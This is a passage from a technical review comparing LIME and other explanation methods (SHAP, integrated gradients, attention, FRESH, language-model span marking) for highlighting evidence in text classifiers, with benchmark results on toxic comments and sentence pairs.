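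In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 248 complete documents with marked evidence, some of it marked by another language model. The trained model's evidence overlapped with the coders' marks in 67.1% of cases. Adding 200,000 short phrases paired with codes raised this to 74.5%. Many of those phrases came from using a language model to find supporting evidence in documents that had only codes, so document labels were useful even without LIME.

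For a telehealth service, it would make sense to mark about 50 chats before choosing a method. The developer could set aside 20 for testing, train a highlighter on 10, 20 and then 30 of the others, and compare each version with LIME and TF-IDF on the test chats. If the highlighter is already ahead when trained on 30 chats, marking more is probably a better use of time than tuning LIME.

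## Tests on offensive comments and sentence pairs

The telehealth study was a difficult test for LIME because its labels had little to do with the words doctors wanted to see. Labels on offensive comments are much closer to the reader's purpose, because a moderator reviewing a comment labelled "toxic" wants to find the toxic words. The same is true of sentence pairs from tests of logical inference, where annotators marked the words that justify the label.

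### The SemEval-2021 competition

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the toxic parts of online comments. The organisers took comments that most raters had judged toxic and asked up to seven people per comment to highlight the parts responsible. A character counts as toxic if most of those people marked it. Most marked passages are single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot". Teams could train on 7,939 marked comments, and the organisers scored their programs on another 2,000.

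The organisers computed an F1 score over characters instead of words for each comment, then averaged the results. Suppose a program highlights "silly" and "stupid" in "Please people, stop using these silly, stupid emoticons", but not the comma and space between them. It has highlighted 11 characters. The table shows its score for three invented sets of marks.

| Annotators marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
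|---|---|---|---|
| "silly, stupid", with the comma and space | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| "stupid" | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| nothing | – | – | 0 |

If the annotators marked nothing in a comment, a program gets an F1 of 1 if it also highlights nothing and 0 otherwise. Because 19.7% of the test comments have no marks, a program that never highlights anything would score 19.7 out of 100, more than the 12.2 scored by the organisers' random baseline, which marks half of the characters.

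The best model in *HamiltonDinggg at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Ding and Jurgens, 2021) scored 67.5 overall but only 5.8 on comments in which the annotators had marked nothing, which implies about 83 on the others. Those unmarked comments accounted for more than half of the points it lost.

### What comment labels alone achieved

Most teams trained a tagger, a model that learns from marked passages which words to mark. A few instead trained a classifier on comment labels and explained its predictions, and some tried word lists. All tables in this section give F1 out of 100.

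| Method | Trained on marked comments | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry, a combination of taggers | yes | 70.8 |
| List of words often marked in the training data | yes | 65.0 |
| SHAP with BERT | no | 59.9 |
| LIME with a linear SVM | no | 59.2 |
| LIME with logistic regression | no | 58.9 |
| Ready-made word list, expanded version | no | 51.0 |
| Attention weights of an LSTM | no | 49.7 to 50.1 |
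| Word list built from comment labels | no | 41.6 |
| Ready-made word list, short version | no | 33.1 |

LIME did well here, scoring 18 points higher than the word list built from the same kind of labels and less than 12 points below the best entry. But the list of marked words, which ignores context, beat every method that used only comment labels.

The two LIME results come from Benlahbib, Alami and Alami (2021), *LISAC FSDM USMBA at SemEval-2021 Task 5*. They trained the SVM on the TF-IDF scores of single words and word pairs in 169,510 comments, most of them from another collection. They then highlighted words with a LIME weight of at least 0.13. In the emoticons sentence, "silly" had a weight of 0.42 and "stupid" 0.23.

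The result is somewhat flattering, because the training data included the 2,000 test comments, labelled as toxic. Benlahbib and his co-authors did this so that LIME would never have to explain a wrong prediction, and the classifier got all 2,000 right. A moderator dealing with new comments could not do the same, though an organisation highlighting an already labelled archive could. The researchers also ran several experiments to choose the threshold, and the paper doesn't specify which comments they used.

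Pluciński and Klimczak got a very similar result with SHAP and a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They also tried attention weights from an LSTM, which missed many more toxic words. They suggest that the LSTM may attend mainly to one very toxic word, because that is enough to classify the comment. They point out that this word might be enough for a moderator who only wants to know why a comment was flagged. However, the competition's score penalises every missed word.

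### Training a tagger on LIME's highlights

Ding and Jurgens used LIME to produce training data for a tagger. They trained a logistic regression on 800,000 Reddit comments labelled by an automatic toxicity service, ran LIME on another 800,000, and then trained RoBERTa to reproduce LIME's highlights. Without training on people's marks, this tagger scored 61.3, higher than any label-only method in the table. It needs one pass through the network per comment, whereas LIME needs thousands of queries. However, Ding and Jurgens chose LIME's threshold, 0.169, by comparing its highlights with people's marks on 8,629 comments.

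Adding LIME's highlights to the training data didn't help once comments marked by people were available. RoBERTa scored 67.5 when trained only on people's marks, and about 66 when it learned from LIME's highlights first. This seems to be mainly because LIME's highlights were too short. Only 693 of the 800,000 Reddit comments had a highlight of five or more tokens, and RoBERTa marked an average of 7 characters per comment after learning from them, compared with 9 when trained only on people's marks. On the 29 test comments with two or more toxic words in a row, it scored 36.9 with LIME's highlights and 52.3 without them.

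Some of the tagger's apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes. Ding and Jurgens read 200 comments on which the tagger trained on both sources disagreed with the annotators. In about half, the tagger had marked a toxic word that the annotators had missed, such as "idiot" in "this guy is an idiot".

### LIME on BERT, and on comments from another platform

Schouten and colleagues compared LIME with Integrated Gradients, Saliency and DeepLIFT, three methods that use the network's internals. They applied all four to the same BERT classifiers, trained only on comment labels. The data came from two sources, the SemEval comments and HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab. They tested each method on the source the classifier was trained on and on the other source. The table gives F1 on toxic texts, assuming they have already been identified as toxic.

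| Method | SemEval, same source | SemEval, other source | HateXplain, same source | HateXplain, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 64.4 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 42.7 |
| List of marked words | 59.8 | 13.6 | 64.7 | 24.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57.6 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 34.2 |
| Saliency | 53.6 | 33.2 | 44.1 | 39.0 |
| LIME | 45.9 | 17.6 | 40.6 | 23.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 33.7 | 17.5 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
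| Ready-made list, expanded | 46.1 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Ready-made list, short | 36.1 | 36.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

Even on comments from the same source as the training data, LIME did no better than the expanded ready-made list, which requires no classifier and no labels. On comments from another source, the scores of both LIME and the tagger fell by about half on average. The ready-made lists' scores did not fall, because the lists don't depend on training data, and the better of the two lists beat every other method on both collections.

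The classifier can't be the only reason for LIME's losses. On HateXplain, Saliency fell only from 44.1 to 39.0 when the classifier was trained on SemEval, so that classifier still responded to many of the right words. The threshold may also contribute. In a version of the test where the classifier decided which texts to highlight, LIME's best threshold on rescaled weights was 0.264 for SemEval and 0.133 for HateXplain, so a threshold tuned on one would be off by about a factor of two on the other. A developer who tunes a threshold on last year's comments and then moves to a new forum would face the same problem.

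Using the classifier to filter out harmless comments first also becomes risky on unfamiliar comments, though it worked well on familiar ones. With a classifier trained on HateXplain, the expanded list's F1 on toxic SemEval comments fell from 46.1 to 23.4, because the classifier labeled many of them harmless and the program then highlighted nothing in them.

When the classifier and the comments came from the same source, combining the classifier with a ready-made list worked about as well as LIME. Schouten and colleagues averaged the scores on toxic and non-toxic texts. LIME got 62.8 on SemEval and 51.2 on HateXplain, and the expanded list got 62.7 and 54.9. The list method has no threshold to tune and queries the classifier only once per comment, but it requires a good list for the subject. Toxic language has several, but a company sorting complaints about its own products would have to write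 one.

### Harmless texts and typical errors

With a threshold tuned only on toxic texts, LIME highlighted words in almost all the harmless HateXplain posts but in only about half of the harmless SemEval comments. Rescaling may explain much of this difference, because it guarantees a highlight in very short texts. At a threshold of 0.133, every post with seven or fewer distinct words gets a highlight, while at 0.264 only texts with three or fewer are certain to get one. These thresholds come from the version in which the classifier decided first, so the explanation assumes that the ones tuned only on toxic texts were similar.

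When Schouten and colleagues included non-toxic texts in the tuning, LIME's best threshold was 0.5 for both collections. That was the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

They also examined 450 errors on comments from the other source. LIME wasn't included, but Saliency and Integrated Gradients, which use the same kind of classifier, were. These methods missed an openly toxic word in about 37% of their errors. For the ready-made lists, the figure was 20% on HateXplain and 2% on SemEval. The lists made cruder mistakes, such as marking "ho" in "somehow" and "lame" in "blame", which matching whole words would prevent. Taggers sometimes marked the target of an insult, such as "republican", as well as the insult.

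As in Ding and Jurgens's analysis, many of the errors were debatable. Schouten and colleagues doubted the annotators' marks in 23.5% of the SemEval errors and 40.9% of the HateXplain errors.

### Tamil-English comments

Texts with marked passages are especially scarce for mixed languages. In *Zero-shot Code-Mixed Offensive Span Identification through Rationale Extraction*, Ravikiran and Chakravarthi (2022) tested LIME and Integrated Gradients on 876 YouTube comments that combine Tamil and English. They first trained three neural classifiers on comment labels alone. LIME used 5,000 perturbed texts per comment and replaced removed words with the mask token, which are sensible basic settings.

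They then tried to improve the classifiers with artificial data. They collected about 2,900 offensive words, inserted them at random into harmless comments, and trained the classifiers on the resulting 109,961 comments. In the last version, the classifiers also had to predict whether the offensive words were at the start, in the middle or at the end.

| Training data | Method | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
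|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment labels | LIME | 26.4 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| Comment labels | Integrated Gradients | 44.8 | 37.0 | 43.1 |
| Artificial comments | LIME | 25.0 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| Artificial comments | Integrated Gradients | 44.8 | 45.0 | 50.2 |
| Artificial comments with positions | LIME | 47.1 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| Artificial comments with positions | Integrated Gradients | 44.8 | 35.8 | 42.1 |

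LIME's best score is therefore 47.4 and that of Integrated Gradients 50.2. The paper's abstract has them the wrong way round.

The improved versions also use more information than document labels. The offensive words came from passages that people had marked in the training data, and the position labels give the classifier the rough location of the relevant text. A developer could try a ready-made list of offensive words instead, which would not require marked passages.

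With comment labels alone, LIME scored well below the random baseline, which marked half of the characters and got 39.8. Random marking benefits from covering so much text, so LIME's lower score doesn't prove that it ranked the words worse than chance would. The baseline's recall is about 0.5, so an F1 of 39.8 implies that annotators had marked roughly a third of the text. Highlighting every character would then score about 50, a level that only one result in the table reaches, even though such highlighting would not help a moderator.

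This also casts doubt on LIME's improvement with position labels. The program removed only words with a weight below −0.01, so it highlighted every word with a weight of zero. If most words had weights near zero with the new classifiers, LIME would have highlighted nearly the whole comment and scored almost 50. The three classifiers' scores are within 0.6 points of one another, which fits that explanation. Precision and recall would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only F1.

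LIME scored much lower on longer comments. With comment labels alone, its scores were 37 to 47 for comments under 30 characters, 32 to 33 for those of 30 to 50 characters, and 19 to 23 for those over 50. Integrated Gradients' scores fell much less, to between 35 and 42 for the longest group. Ravikiran and Chakravarthi suspect that the surrogate was too weak, or that random masking produced text too unlike the training data. Sampling noise is a less likely cause, because 5,000 samples are plenty for a comment of a dozen words.

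Some of the results for Integrated Gradients may be wrong. BERT scores 44.8 with all three kinds of training data, which would be an unlikely coincidence. With position labels, RoBERTa's overall score of 35.8 is lower than its score in each of the three length groups (45.9, 50.7 and 42.7), which is impossible if the overall score is their average.

### Sentence pairs

LIME matches human marks best on the e-SNLI dataset, which is used for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). For example, "The kids are frowning" contradicts "Children smiling and waving at a camera".

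In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019) ran LIME twice on each pair, once removing words from the premise and once from the hypothesis. The classifier was an LSTM with attention that got about 81% of the labels right. They compared LIME with the classifier's own attention weights, with attention trained to concentrate on fewer words, and with Anchors, which looks for a set of words that is enough to preserve the prediction. They also trained a tagger on the human marks.

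| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger trained on marks | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| Attention, trained to concentrate | 22.2 | 57.8 | – |
| Attention | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |

LIME scored within four points of the tagger on both sentences and far above ordinary attention. As a baseline, highlighting every word would have a precision of 18.5% on the premise and 35.2% on the hypothesis, giving F1 scores of about 31 and 52 respectively. Ordinary attention scored below this on both sentences, while LIME beat the baseline by 22 points on the premise and 10 on the hypothesis.

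The tagger was a fairly weak competitor. It tended to mark words that people often highlight, such as "man" and "dog", whether or not they mattered for the pair. LIME avoids this mistake because it tests whether each word affects the particular prediction. Better use of the human highlights later widened the gap. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) trained the classifier's attention on them and beat all earlier methods on the hypothesis by 3.1 points.

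LIME's main disadvantage was its running time, which Thorne and colleagues measured at 64 seconds per pair on a single processor thread. A modern graphics processor would be much faster, but LIME would still need thousands of queries, while attention needs only one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME with other methods and reports opposite results for two languages. It trains classifiers on HateXplain and on BullySent, a set of posts in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). Training rewarded each classifier for explanations that matched human marks, so these are not label-only results. The paper then selects words either by rank (top K) or with a threshold, and computes F1 over words.

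| Method | HateXplain, top K | HateXplain, threshold | BullySent, top K | BullySent, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 58 | 60 | 21 | 17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39 | 44 | 23 | 22 |
| Gradient × input | 38 | 35 | 16 | 12 |
| LIME | 19 | 22 | 45 | 34 |

LIME ranked last on HateXplain and first on BullySent. The researchers trained a different classifier for each row, using that row's explanation method. Attention's lead on HateXplain therefore shows how well a classifier can learn to attend to the words people mark, not that attention is a better way to explain an ordinary classifier.

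LIME was also at a disadvantage because the researchers, to save time, used only 128 perturbed texts per post, which makes the noise in the weights about six times as large as with the default 5,000. They also limited LIME to fewer than ten words per post but allowed the other methods up to 25. On HateXplain, deleting LIME's top words lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.25, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients, so LIME probably missed words that the classifier used.

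These handicaps applied to BullySent too, which makes LIME's lead there more surprising. The researchers suggest that deleting words captures Hinglish cues better than attention or gradients do. Another possible explanation is that the tokenizer splits Hinglish words into many fragments, which the other methods have to score separately and combine, while LIME removes whole words. Removing whole words also has a drawback, since the researchers found that LIME often missed parts of compound slurs.

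*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses 11,498 human-annotated examples to compare taggers with language models given instructions but no training on the task. *ToxiTrace* (2026) tests on 2,533 Chinese texts with marked passages and uses classifiers trained only on toxic and non-toxic labels as baselines. *X-MuTeST* (2026) combines a classifier's top words with words selected by a language model. Highlighting both sets can only raise recall, but precision falls if the language model adds irrelevant words.

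### Why LIME's rank differs between studies

LIME's score depended heavily on the classifier. On the same SemEval test comments, it scored 59.2 with a linear SVM and 45.9 with BERT. Neural networks often respond badly to missing words, but that may not explain the lower score, because SHAP also removes words and scored 59.9 with a different BERT. The amount of training data is another possible cause, since the SVM was trained on about ten times as many comments as the BERT that LIME explained.

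LIME's rank also depends on the methods it is compared with. It easily beat attention on sentence pairs, where nobody had trained the attention to match human marks, but lost badly to it on HateXplain, where Qureshi and colleagues had trained it to do so. In Schouten and colleagues' test, Integrated Gradients beat LIME on both collections without such training. This is better evidence that LIME is a poor choice for BERT classifiers when the developer has access to the network.

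Some low scores reflect how words were selected more than the quality of LIME's weights. F1 depends on the threshold for selecting words, which ranged from one tuned on thousands of marked comments to a fixed −0.01 in the Tamil-English study. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) calls such measures "hard" and notes that they ignore how important each word is. It also uses "soft" measures such as PR-AUC, which score the ranking without a threshold. Mihaila and colleagues used soft measures on HateXplain, and LIME still came last, although their baseline may have explained the wrong class.

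The share of marked text also affects the scores, which makes it hard to compare F1 across datasets. An F1 of 47 would be respectable on the SemEval comments, where annotators marked little of the text, but on the Tamil-English comments, highlighting everything scores higher. Anyone testing LIME on a new collection should also score three simple alternatives: highlighting nothing, everything, or only the words on a ready-made list.

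## Other ways to get highlights without marked passages

Several other methods can turn a trained classifier into a highlighter with far fewer queries than LIME. A large language model can also mark passages without a classifier.

### SHAP: the same regression with a different kernel

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the classifier's score among the words. It uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint payoff. If the words are added to an empty text one at a time, the score can change with each addition. A word's Shapley value is the change in score when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders.

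In "chest pain since Monday", "chest" adds its 0.30 only if "pain" is already present. "Pain" comes before "chest" in half of the orders, so "chest" gets 0.15. "Pain" gets its own 0.50 plus the remaining 0.15, and "since" and "Monday" get exactly zero. These values and the empty text's 0.10 add up to 0.90, the classifier's actual probability, whereas LIME's surrogate predicted 0.83.

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it has no penalty or word limit and weights each perturbed text by

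π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

Here d is the number of distinct words, k is the number that remain, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text. In practice, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the regression has to match the classifier exactly on those two texts. Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP. For a text of four words, the two kernels divide the weight as follows:

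| Words removed | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 27% |
| 3 | 9% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.02% | exact match required |

The difference is larger in long texts. For a text with 100 distinct words, the versions that keep only one word get about 10% of the weight in Kernel SHAP and almost none in LIME. Such versions matter because they isolate the effects of a few words, according to *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021). They are also very unnatural input for a neural classifier, so Kernel SHAP depends even more than LIME on how the classifier handles text with missing words.

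Lundberg and Lee chose Shapley values for SHAP because only they satisfy three conditions: the weights add up to the classifier's score, absent words get zero, and a word's weight can't fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. LIME's kernel can violate the first and third conditions. SHAP helps a highlighter most when cues are redundant. If any of three words is enough for the label, each gets 0.33 from SHAP but about 0.17 from LIME in a long text, so a threshold of 0.20 would keep all three only with SHAP. SHAP doesn't help with combinations. If three words add 0.30 only when they occur together, each gets 0.10, slightly less than LIME's 0.13.

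SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs. Computing exact values requires a query for every combination of words, or 16 queries for four words and over a million for 20. Kernel SHAP therefore normally uses a sample of combinations, so it has sampling noise, as LIME does. For a linear classifier with independent features, Lundberg and Lee calculate each word's SHAP value directly by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the word's value in the text and its average value. Most words are absent from most documents, so their average values are near zero and the ranking should be close to that of coefficient × TF-IDF.

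### Integrated gradients

The gradient measures how fast a neural classifier's output changes when one number in a token's embedding changes. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for a whole text.

The gradient at the text itself can miss important words. Take the classifier that returns 1 if a text contains "refund" or "reimburse", and treat each word as a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). With both words present, slightly reducing one leaves the output at 1, so both have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to avoid this problem. The method starts from a neutral input, the baseline, and averages the gradients along a straight line to the real text:

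IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the classifier, x the text, x′ the baseline, i one number in an embedding, and α the fraction of the way from the baseline to the text. A token's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. The scores of all the tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

In the "urgent" example, the gradient for "pain" is 0.50 + 0.30α, which averages 0.65, and the gradient for "chest" is 0.30α, which averages 0.15. The table compares the methods on both examples.

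| Word | Gradient at the text | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| chest | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| since, Monday | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| refund, reimburse | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| please, overdue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the smaller input, while SHAP splits it equally. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

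The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per text, compared with LIME's default of 5,000 queries, and uses no random sampling. But it requires access to the network, and the developer must choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings for text and recommend checking that the baseline's score is close to zero. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open research question. The inputs along the line between the baseline and the text are also unnatural, because a half-strength embedding of "pain" doesn't correspond to any word.

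Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and gives four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets.

Integrated gradients beat LIME on both collections of offensive comments that Schouten and colleagues tested. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) is a broader comparison that includes simpler gradient methods but not integrated gradients. It tested three types of neural network on three datasets and averaged several measures, including faithfulness and agreement with human marks. A gradient method came first in seven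 of the nine combinations of network and dataset, and LIME came first in two. The table shows the results for BERT, with higher scores being better.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
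| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Random scores beat two of the real methods on film reviews, so small differences in that column mean little. LIME scored higher than sampled Shapley values in six of the nine combinations.

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine the numbers for each token. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out differences, but a more likely cause is that positive and negative numbers cancel out in the average. They don't cancel when the method takes the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares). But a length is never negative, so using it also highlights words that count against the class. To catch these words, a developer could delete each top-ranked word once and leave it uncoloured if the class's score rises.

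### Attention weights

Attention weights are available after a single pass through the network, so they are the cheapest scores to obtain.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, shows what they leave out. In its single-layer network, a token contributes its attention weight times a number s, which measures how strongly the token's content pushes the score up or down. In a long text, LIME's weight for a word is roughly

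1.5 × (attention × s for the word − attention × s for the placeholder)

averaged over the network's attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights. The formula for the gradient also takes into account the final layer, which helps determine s, and adds the effect of the word on the attention weights themselves. The attention weights alone ignore s.

Suppose a restaurant review contains "superb", "overpriced" and "table", each with an attention weight of 0.10, and with s values of +2, −2 and 0 respectively. Highlighting by attention gives all three words the same colour, whereas LIME gives them weights of about +0.30, −0.30 and 0 if the placeholder contributes nothing. Attention weights are never negative, and unless the network has separate attention for each class, the highlights are the same whichever class the developer wants to explain.

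Developers must also choose how to combine the heads. Averaging them and taking the highest value can give very different explanations. In one of the paper's examples, though, both ranked "popular" first, and no other method did.

Attention has another problem in networks with more layers. The representation of each word already contains information from the words around it, as *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) points out, so a high weight at "pain" may partly reflect "chest". Attention did worse than LIME on both the toxic comments and the sentence pairs, except where researchers had trained it to match human marks.

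### Classifiers that select their evidence first

Another approach is to build a classifier that can read only the highlighted words. Earlier systems trained the selecting and classifying parts together, which made the results unstable. In one test on film-review sentences, such a system's F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the random seed. Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

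1. Train a classifier on whole documents and their labels, and score the words with any explanation method.
2. Keep a fixed share of each document, either the top-scoring words or the continuous passage with the highest total score.
3. Train a second classifier on these extracts and the same document labels.

For a new document, the second classifier receives only the extract, which is also the text highlighted for the reader. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, so attention weights are acceptable here. The table compares the F1 of a classifier given the whole document with that of the best of four versions of FRESH.

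| Texts | Share kept | Full text | Extract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Clinical-trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Passages with questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss was largest on single sentences, where 20% is only three or four words. For the last three datasets, Jain and colleagues based the share on how much people had marked, so those results didn't rely on document labels alone.

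High accuracy doesn't prove that the extracts are well chosen. People identified the sentiment of full film reviews 92% of the time from FRESH's continuous extracts, and 84% of the time from random passages of the same length. On the question passages, they scored 69% with FRESH's extracts, 65% with random ones and 87% with passages people had marked.

FRESH guarantees that the second classifier used nothing outside the extract. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, FRESH can't explain why the first classifier chose that extract or how the second used it. They used attention and gradients for scoring, and they mention LIME as an option but did not test it. LIME would be slow because every training document would need its own explanation.

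### Training a network to produce the highlights

A developer with many texts to explain can save computation by doing most of it once, in training. Berman and colleagues did this with a network that marks DNA sequences by multiplying each token's embedding by a mask value between 0 and 1, which weakens the embedding without changing its direction. The network is trained to keep neighbouring mask values similar and the visible area within set limits. The classifier should still predict the right class from the masked input, but be uncertain when given only what the mask hides. The method needs document labels and access to the classifier's embeddings and gradients, but no marked passages.

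Training the network took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and producing masks for 103,638 test sequences took another 20 minutes. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence at each of three classification levels, or about a month per level for the whole test set. By these figures, the network saves time once there are more than about 2,200 sequences to explain at one level.

The researchers leave applying the method to text for future work. They compared the masks with LIME only on speed and one example. About 67% of the mask values were above 0.5, so a highlighter with that threshold would colour about two thirds of the input. A developer would have to set much tighter limits on the visible area, and how that would affect accuracy is unknown.

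In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) instead trained a small network to predict the weights that LIME or SHAP would give. The network takes the classifier's final embeddings for a word and for the whole sentence, transforms both in the same way, and uses their similarity as the word's weight. It needs LIME or SHAP scores to learn from, so PLEX avoids perturbed texts only after training. For each task, they used 400 sentences per class. Computing the scores took about one hour with LIME or three with SHAP, and training took about six more hours.

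After that, explaining a short sentence took 0.52 seconds, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with only 256 perturbed texts. After about 4,900 sentences, the time saved equals seven hours of preparation.

The paper's abstract reports more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but the detailed results are weaker. On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. LIME's noise probably explains only part of this, because LIME kept most of its top words between runs in Burger and colleagues' test. In another comparison, PLEX and SHAP agreed on the sign of 98% of the words that either method gave a weight of at least 0.05 in absolute value, but sign agreement is weak evidence about which words a program would highlight.

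PLEX also reproduces LIME's systematic errors, such as low weights for redundant cues. Ding and Jurgens trained a tagger on LIME's highlights of Reddit comments. It has the same drawback but needs only the text, so it works even when the developer can't access the classifier's embeddings.

### Asking a language model to mark the passages

A developer can skip the classifier and give a large language model an instruction such as "mark the symptoms, when they began, and any medication". This needs no labels, and the instruction can describe what the reader wants. A doctor could get "coughing", "Tuesday" and "ibuprofen" highlighted even though "cold or flu" is the only available label.

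The program still has to locate the marks in the original text. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared three ways of doing this:

- **Tagging:** the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the passages.
- **Matching:** the model lists the passages, and a program searches for them in the text.
- **Indexing:** the model gives the positions where each passage starts and ends.

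Tagging was the most consistent but uses the most output. With matching, the model may "correct" the text it copies, so the search can't find it. One model, for example, changed "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens". Repeated words also cause problems. If the model returns "pain" and the word appears twice, it is unclear which one to highlight. Asking the model to specify the occurrence raised F1 by 30 to 50 points in a test full of repetitions. Indexing worked badly because models miscount characters, unless position numbers were inserted into the text. Semin and colleagues also developed a version of matching that restricts the model's output to passages from the input, but it works only with models that the developer runs locally.

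Accuracy depends heavily on the task. The best F1, out of 100, was 89.8 for names of people, places and organisations, 52.9 for grammatical errors and only 14.2 for translation errors. All the models were open, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. The gap between tasks still suggests that a specific instruction such as "mark every drug name" is much more reliable than a vague one such as "mark what matters".

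Marking evidence for a statement is closer to highlighting the reasons for a label. For *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) had two people mark the smallest parts of a text that supported a claim, for 186 claims in Czech or Slovak. The annotators agreed at an F1 of 48. The two best models scored 55 and 56 against one set of marks, counting only texts where their output was valid. The least reliable model returned invalid output, such as passages that weren't in the text, in 61.8% of cases. Excluding failures may remove the hardest texts, so these scores don't establish that the models were better than people.

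People's marks aren't always reliable either. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models and paid workers mark errors in automatically written texts, and also tested the models on propaganda. The researchers checked a sample of the models' marks without knowing which model had made each one and judged 49.5% correct, compared with 45.3% in a separate sample of the workers' marks. The workers' sample included no propaganda, on which the models did worse, so the comparison is only approximate. The models often marked a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and they also marked trivial details such as rounded numbers. Sometimes they misread the data and reported that information was missing when it was there.

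In a preliminary test, detailed instructions raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.20 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.20 to 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding five examples helped Llama but not DeepSeek. In Li and colleagues' study, examples greatly improved Gemini's marking of evidence for medical codes. A developer should therefore test examples on a few marked documents before relying on them.

Language models are much cheaper than human annotators. Kasner and colleagues paid workers about USD 500 to annotate 1,000 texts of about 118 words each, while o3-mini cost USD 3.60 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet USD 10.50. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) combines several models' annotations of opinions in reviews and reports a cost of 1.7 to 3.6 cents per sentence, 15 to 30 times less than one pass by a human annotator.

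The passages a language model marks don't show what any particular classifier used. In "Sent via app: coughing badly since Tuesday", a language model asked to justify "cold or flu" would probably mark "coughing badly". If the clinic's classifier actually relies on "app", the highlights hide that fault. This remains a risk even when the same language model chooses the label and marks the passages, because it can mark a convincing passage that had little to do with its choice.

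The developer can check whether the marked words affect a classifier's prediction by running the deletion test on them, and on random words for comparison. Alternatively, the language model can select the passages in a system like FRESH. The second classifier then receives only the marked passages, so the reader knows that its prediction used no other text from the document.

### Comparing the methods

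The table is for developers who have already trained a classifier, if the method needs one. "Document" in the labels column means training the classifier or the highlighter requires document labels. Every method needs some marked documents to test whether readers would agree with the highlights.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Cost per new text | Labels | What a highlight means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
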